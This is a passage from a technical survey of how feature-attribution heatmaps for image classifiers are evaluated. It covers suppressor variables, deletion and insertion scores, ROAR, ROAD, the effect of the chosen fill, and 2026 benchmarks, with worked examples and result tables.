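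For simplicity, let η be 1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the illness. The reading x₁ is then 2, 0 or −2. A reading of 0 occurs half the time and is ambiguous, so a classifier using only x₁ is right 75% of the time. The interference sensor alone gives no information about the illness, but using it with x₁ raises the accuracy to 100%. The table shows the attributions of x₁ and x₂ for an ill patient and a healthy one, both with η = 1.

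| Method | Ill: input (2, 1), output 1 | Healthy: input (0, 1), output −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, integrated gradients (reference 0) | 2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Marginal resampling | 2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Conditional resampling | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

For the healthy patient, occlusion attributes the whole output to the sensor that carries no information about the illness. Conditional draws avoid this for the ill patient, because the interference can already be inferred from a reading of 2, but they don't avoid it when the reading is ambiguous. Permutation importance also credits the suppressor, since shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, compared with 4 for shuffling x₁.

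Wilming and colleagues count this as an error. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the label, and they show that the gradient, permutation importance and other common methods break this rule. They worry that a doctor will take the highlighted sensor for a sign of disease. In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), LIME and SHAP also failed to rule out suppressors.

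Janzing and colleagues and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* take the other view, that an attribution describes the classifier and not the disease. This classifier does respond to x₂. If the interference sensor broke and always returned 0, a quarter of the patients would get a score of 2, a quarter would get −2, and half would get an uninformative 0. The hospital would not learn of this risk from a method that assigned x₂ no influence.

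For a test of the classifier, the second view is more convincing. Wilming and colleagues favour the "pattern" from Haufe's work, the covariance between each feature and the output. It gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, as they want. A black-box tester can calculate it by running the classifier on real data. But because it involves no intervention, it has the opposite fault and would give both of the lender's duplicated entries the same score.

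The dispute also affects benchmark design. Zhou and colleagues argue that methods measuring contributions to performance should ignore any feature that is independent of the label, because relying on it can only harm accuracy. That is true of their example, a white border added to random images, but not of the interference sensor.

### How closely planted causes resemble real ones

A planted watermark is an unusually easy target because it has a known location and is the only thing in the image that predicts the label perfectly. Real shortcuts tend to be weaker and to overlap with legitimate evidence. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied partly on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image. In the lesion audit, colour was both a medical sign and a possible effect of the lighting. There is little reason to trust a method on such images if it fails to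 find a watermark, but finding one doesn't show that the method will find a subtler cause.

FunnyBirds has a similar limit. Hesse and colleagues report that real backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed their measurements, because the networks learned to ignore them. They still recommend testing methods on natural images as well. *Scrutinizing XAI* reports that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields, and recommends simulations that imitate the data of each application.

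Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining the real classifier, developers train one that must use a known artefact and check that the chosen method finds it. An outside tester can do this with her own classifier, but the result may not carry over to the developer's network, since results in FunnyBirds differed between networks.

Without a planted cause, researchers have to fall back on comparing maps with areas that people have marked. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, scored seven methods on 500 skin-lesion images by how well their maps overlapped with outlines of the lesions. LIME came second on average, well ahead of plain integrated gradients. But the ranking depended on how strong an attribution had to be to count as highlighted. LIME ranked fourth at a cut-off of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its score was the same at both.

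## Grading heatmaps by deleting pixels

Outlines drawn by people show where a lesion is but not which pixels a classifier used, and most images have no outlines. Researchers therefore usually grade a heatmap by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's output falls. This is occlusion used to grade other attributions rather than to produce one.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, motivate this test with three heatmaps of a handwritten 3. The first is random. The second covers the whole digit, which looks sensible but does not explain why the classifier didn't output 8 or 9. The third highlights the middle bar and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. Most people would prefer the third, but the researchers wanted a measure that did not depend on what people find plausible.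 They altered regions of each image in the order given by the heatmap and recorded the fall in the classifier's score. On three photograph collections, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best on this test. LRP passes the output score back through the network so that the total stays the same at every layer.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues defined two widely used versions of the test in the RISE paper. For the deletion score, the tester replaces pixels with a constant colour, from the most to the least important, and records the probability of the class after each step. For the insertion score, the tester starts from a blurred copy and restores the real pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, roughly the mean of the recorded probabilities. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

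Suppose a photograph of a Pomeranian has three regions, and hiding some of them with grey gives these probabilities of "Pomeranian":

| Visible regions | Probability |
|---|---|
| Face, body, grass | 0.9 |
| Face, body | 0.9 |
| Face, grass | 0.8 |
| Body, grass | 0.3 |
| Face | 0.7 |
| Body | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0 |
| None | 0 |

If a heatmap ranks the face first, then the body, then the grass, its deletion score is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.30. Its insertion score, starting from a grey image, is (0 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.625. A heatmap with the opposite ranking gets a deletion score of 0.625 and an insertion score of 0.30. The scores swap because, if both tests use the same fill, inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order, but in reverse sequence.

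Deletion and insertion scores both suit black-box testing, since a test with 100 steps takes 101 queries per image and needs no human annotation. The two scores can rank heatmaps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. It favors deletion because the first few altered images are close to the original, whereas its insertion test starts from a black image.

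### The fill affects the grade

The test is partly circular because it uses occlusion to decide which attributions to trust, and the classifier may respond to the covering itself as well as to the loss of the pixels underneath. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from the RISE paper in which covering about 4% of the pixels changed the classification. This could have happened because RISE found the decisive pixels or because the classifier reacted to the specks that replaced them.

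Suppose a second classifier also gives the complete Pomeranian photograph 0.9, but gives it 0.1 as soon as any region is grey. Every heatmap then has a deletion score of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.30, the same as the better heatmap had for the first classifier. A low deletion score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a random ranking.

Occlusion also has an advantage in the first step. The region with the highest occlusion score is, by definition, the one whose removal lowers the output the most, so no other heatmap can do better at that step if the test uses the same regions and fill. The advantage can disappear in later steps. In the photograph with two dogs, occlusion gave both dogs and the grass a score of zero, so it provides no useful order for removing them.

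Zhang and McMillan optimised heatmaps directly for the insertion score. These heatmaps scored highest of all the methods they compared, but were fragmented and noisy. When they switched off the internal channels that had supported each original prediction and repeated the insertion test on two convolutional networks, about 80% of the score remained. The highlighted pixels therefore raised the output largely through features other than those behind the original prediction. Heatmaps that were not optimised for the score may not have this problem, but a black-box tester cannot check, because switching off channels requires access to the network's internals.

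### ROAR retrains the classifier after each removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar images. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker who criticised permutation importance with Mentch.) Their test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every training and test image.
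2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this accuracy with the result of removing random pixels.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better heatmap. The full study covered 18 gradient-based methods, three image collections and five levels of removal. It required 2,700 training runs, with five networks for each altered data set and a variant that kept the top pixels instead of removing them.

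The random ranking shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly. Removing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from missing information.

A small experiment in which the informative features were known in advance supports the same conclusion. Only four of the 16 features were informative, and Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, making the ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

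The next table shows the accuracy of networks retrained on ImageNet with the top 90% of pixels removed. The edge filter and the random ranking do not use the classifier.

| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

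The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat it either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than all the others.

The poor result for the basic methods depends partly on how the test treats negative attributions. The ranking treated pixels with large negative values as the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values, so that only their size counted, the basic methods slightly beat the random ranking. The poor result is good evidence against removing pixels in order of signed attribution, but weaker evidence that gradients contain no useful information about importance.

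### The retrained network is a different classifier

The main objection to ROAR is that it grades a heatmap of one network by the accuracy of another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information.

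The lender's duplicated input shows how serious the second possibility is. The classifier uses only x₁, but x₂ always has the same value, so removing x₁ and retraining produces a classifier that uses x₂ and is just as accurate. A heatmap that correctly gives all the credit to x₁ therefore gets the same grade as one that gives it all to x₂. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal when features are redundant, but that doesn't help here, because accuracy falls only when both entries are gone, in whichever order they were removed.

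ROAR thus measures how well a heatmap highlights the information that a network of this kind could learn to use, which may differ from what the existing classifier uses.

### ROAD hides the shape of the removed area

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem with retraining. If the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good heatmap highlights the object, and the test replaces it with a patch of average colour. The retrained network can still get every answer right from the patch's position, so accuracy does not fall and the good heatmap gets a bad grade.

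They describe this leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels the tester removed) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that the retrained network can use. The right side adds the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known to the information in the mask alone, then subtracts the information that the mask would add to the altered image. In the left-or-right task, the mask contains one bit about the class. With a plain patch, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill hid the mask perfectly, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the heatmap's grade would be correct.

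The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. A random mask leaks nothing about the class, so some of the advantage of random rankings in ROAR may have come from this difference.

Their alternative, ROAD (short for "remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the fill before noise is 1.6/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.4. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

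Rong and colleagues used both fills to rank eight heatmap methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. The table shows the rank correlation between different tests, where 1 means the methods came out in the same order.

| Tests compared | Average colour | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
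| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the ranking of methods once the fill was better. This answers the objection that the test grades a different network, and it cuts the time for grading one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. A black-box tester who has the true labels can run ROAD. ROAD also changed some conclusions. With average-colour fill and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods when the most important pixels were deleted first and the best when the least important were deleted first. With the neighbour fill, it was the best in both cases.

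Two tests can share a bias, so their agreement does not show that either is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that a heatmap with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score. In its experiments, simple processing that ignored the model often improved scores on both ROAR and ROAD, because both tests are biased towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own heatmaps raised their ROAR result to the level of the best methods. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Scattered removals leave similar pixels nearby, while removals based on a smooth map clear a whole area at once.

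### Forty ways of removing pixels

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues described conflicts between explanations of the same prediction as the "disagreement problem". Deletion tests should help users choose between conflicting heatmaps, but Blücher and colleagues show that the tests also give conflicting results. The next table gives their rankings of three methods, from best to worst, for two of the fills they compared. "Gradient" means the absolute value of the gradient.

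| Fill | Most influential removed first | Least influential removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from other training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

Changing either the fill or the order of removal moves integrated gradients from first place to last. In the full experiment, Blücher and colleagues combined five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 removal strategies. They used each strategy to rank six gradient-based or LRP methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most influential regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first gave 23. Someone promoting a new method could look for a strategy that ranks it first.

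The tests disagree partly because they differ in how far a heatmap can beat chance. Let R be the mean output when the regions are removed in random order. In the Pomeranian example, R is (0.9 + 0.667 + 0.3 + 0)/4 = 0.467. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a deletion score can improve on chance by at most R, and the score for removing the least influential regions first can improve by at most 1 − R. If the fill lowers the output so much that R is near 0, even an excellent heatmap has almost the same deletion score as a random one. The same happens to the score for removing the least influential regions first if the fill lowers the output so little that R is near 1.

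Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two tests:

combined score = mean output, least influential first − mean output, most influential first

For the better Pomeranian heatmap, this is 0.625 − 0.30 = 0.325. For the classifier that reacts to any grey region, it is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, as it should be, because the test cannot distinguish the heatmaps. Across the 40 strategies, the combined score produced seven rankings instead of 17 or 23, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods in the lower places. The variance of the score for LRP was also much lower, at 0.0005 compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate tests.

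The circularity is smaller but still present. In a final comparison on ResNet-50, with the photograph divided into 25 regions and a fill based on the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when calculated with the same fill as the test and 0.40 when calculated with the average colour. LRP scored 0.35, one-at-a-time resampling 0.33 and integrated gradients 0.23. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values scored highest even with a different fill from the test. But the Shapley calculation still hid the same 25 regions as the test, whereas the gradient methods produced a value for each pixel, which the test then averaged within each region. The comparison fairly measures what hiding those regions does, but it is less fair as a general measure of faithfulness.

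### Benchmarks from 2026

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, from a workshop at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, compares occlusion with ten methods that need access to the network. It tests them on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and the image part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The table shows some of the results on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each entry gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better). Guided integrated gradients follows a different path from the reference to the image than ordinary integrated gradients does.

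| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.248, 0.073 | 0.354, 0.192 | 0.289, 0.145 |
| Gradient | 0.187, 0.086 | 0.257, 0.163 | 0.173, 0.093 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320, 0.055 | 0.404, 0.143 | 0.298, 0.068 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279, 0.038 | 0.390, 0.068 | 0.307, 0.065 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501, 0.058 | 0.493, 0.150 | 0.397, 0.068 |
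| Grad-CAM | 0.630, 0.165 | 0.525, 0.138 | 0.384, 0.248 |

Occlusion did worse than integrated gradients on both scores for all three models, despite its built-in advantage. This may be because the benchmark used small patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which gives 484 positions on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Hiding such a small part of a dog rarely changes the label, so many patches probably get scores near zero and are ranked almost arbitrarily. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, which used 25 large regions, methods that remove regions did much better.

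Of the 11 methods tested on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Its maps are coarse, so this result fits the pattern in *Making Sense of Dependence*. A study that reported only one of the two scores could make Grad-CAM look like either the best method or the worst.

The benchmark also averages each method's rank over six measures. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation has the best average, although scrambling the network's weights hardly changes its maps. Two of the six measures match for every method in the table, so the average counts the same result twice. Rankings also differ between kinds of image. On ten sets of medical images, with versions of ResNet-50 trained for each, occlusion had the best average rank for skin lesions and the worst for one set of organ scans.

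Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) propose another fill in *AIM*. They argue that a constant colour creates unnatural inputs, while filling from neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does, can leave useful information in place. AIM first makes an adversarial copy of the input by slightly changing every value to make the classifier's answer worse. It then replaces the selected pixels with the corresponding pixels from this copy. If the heatmap is faithful, replacing its top-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy more than replacing its bottom-ranked ones. For a random ranking, the difference should be close to zero, and AIM generally came closer to zero than the other two fills.

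The experiments cover images, sound and recordings of brain activity, and the image examples come from two small convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and RepVGG-B0. AIM gave the most consistent rankings between the two orders of removal in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and type of feature. An extended version of ROAD was the most consistent in 10, and replacing features with zeros was in 8. For images alone, AIM led ROAD by only five to four. Hsieh and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee an unbiased test.

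AIM also needs the classifier's gradients to make the adversarial copy, so a tester with only an API cannot use it as described. Using gradients could favour gradient-based heatmaps, because the pixels they mark as sensitive are also those where a small adversarial change does the most harm. The comparison includes neither occlusion nor LIME, so it doesn't show how large any such advantage would be.

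With AIM as the fill, the best method differed from the one found with either of the other two fills in all six types of data. For images, it was SmoothGrad-CAM++ instead of Grad-CAM. A developer who wants one heatmap method for general use therefore has to choose a fill before using the benchmark to select a method. An auditor with two conflicting heatmaps of the same photograph has an easier task, because she can cover each map's highest-scoring region with several fills and use random regions of the same size as a control. For two regions, five fills and 20 random regions, this takes 111 queries.
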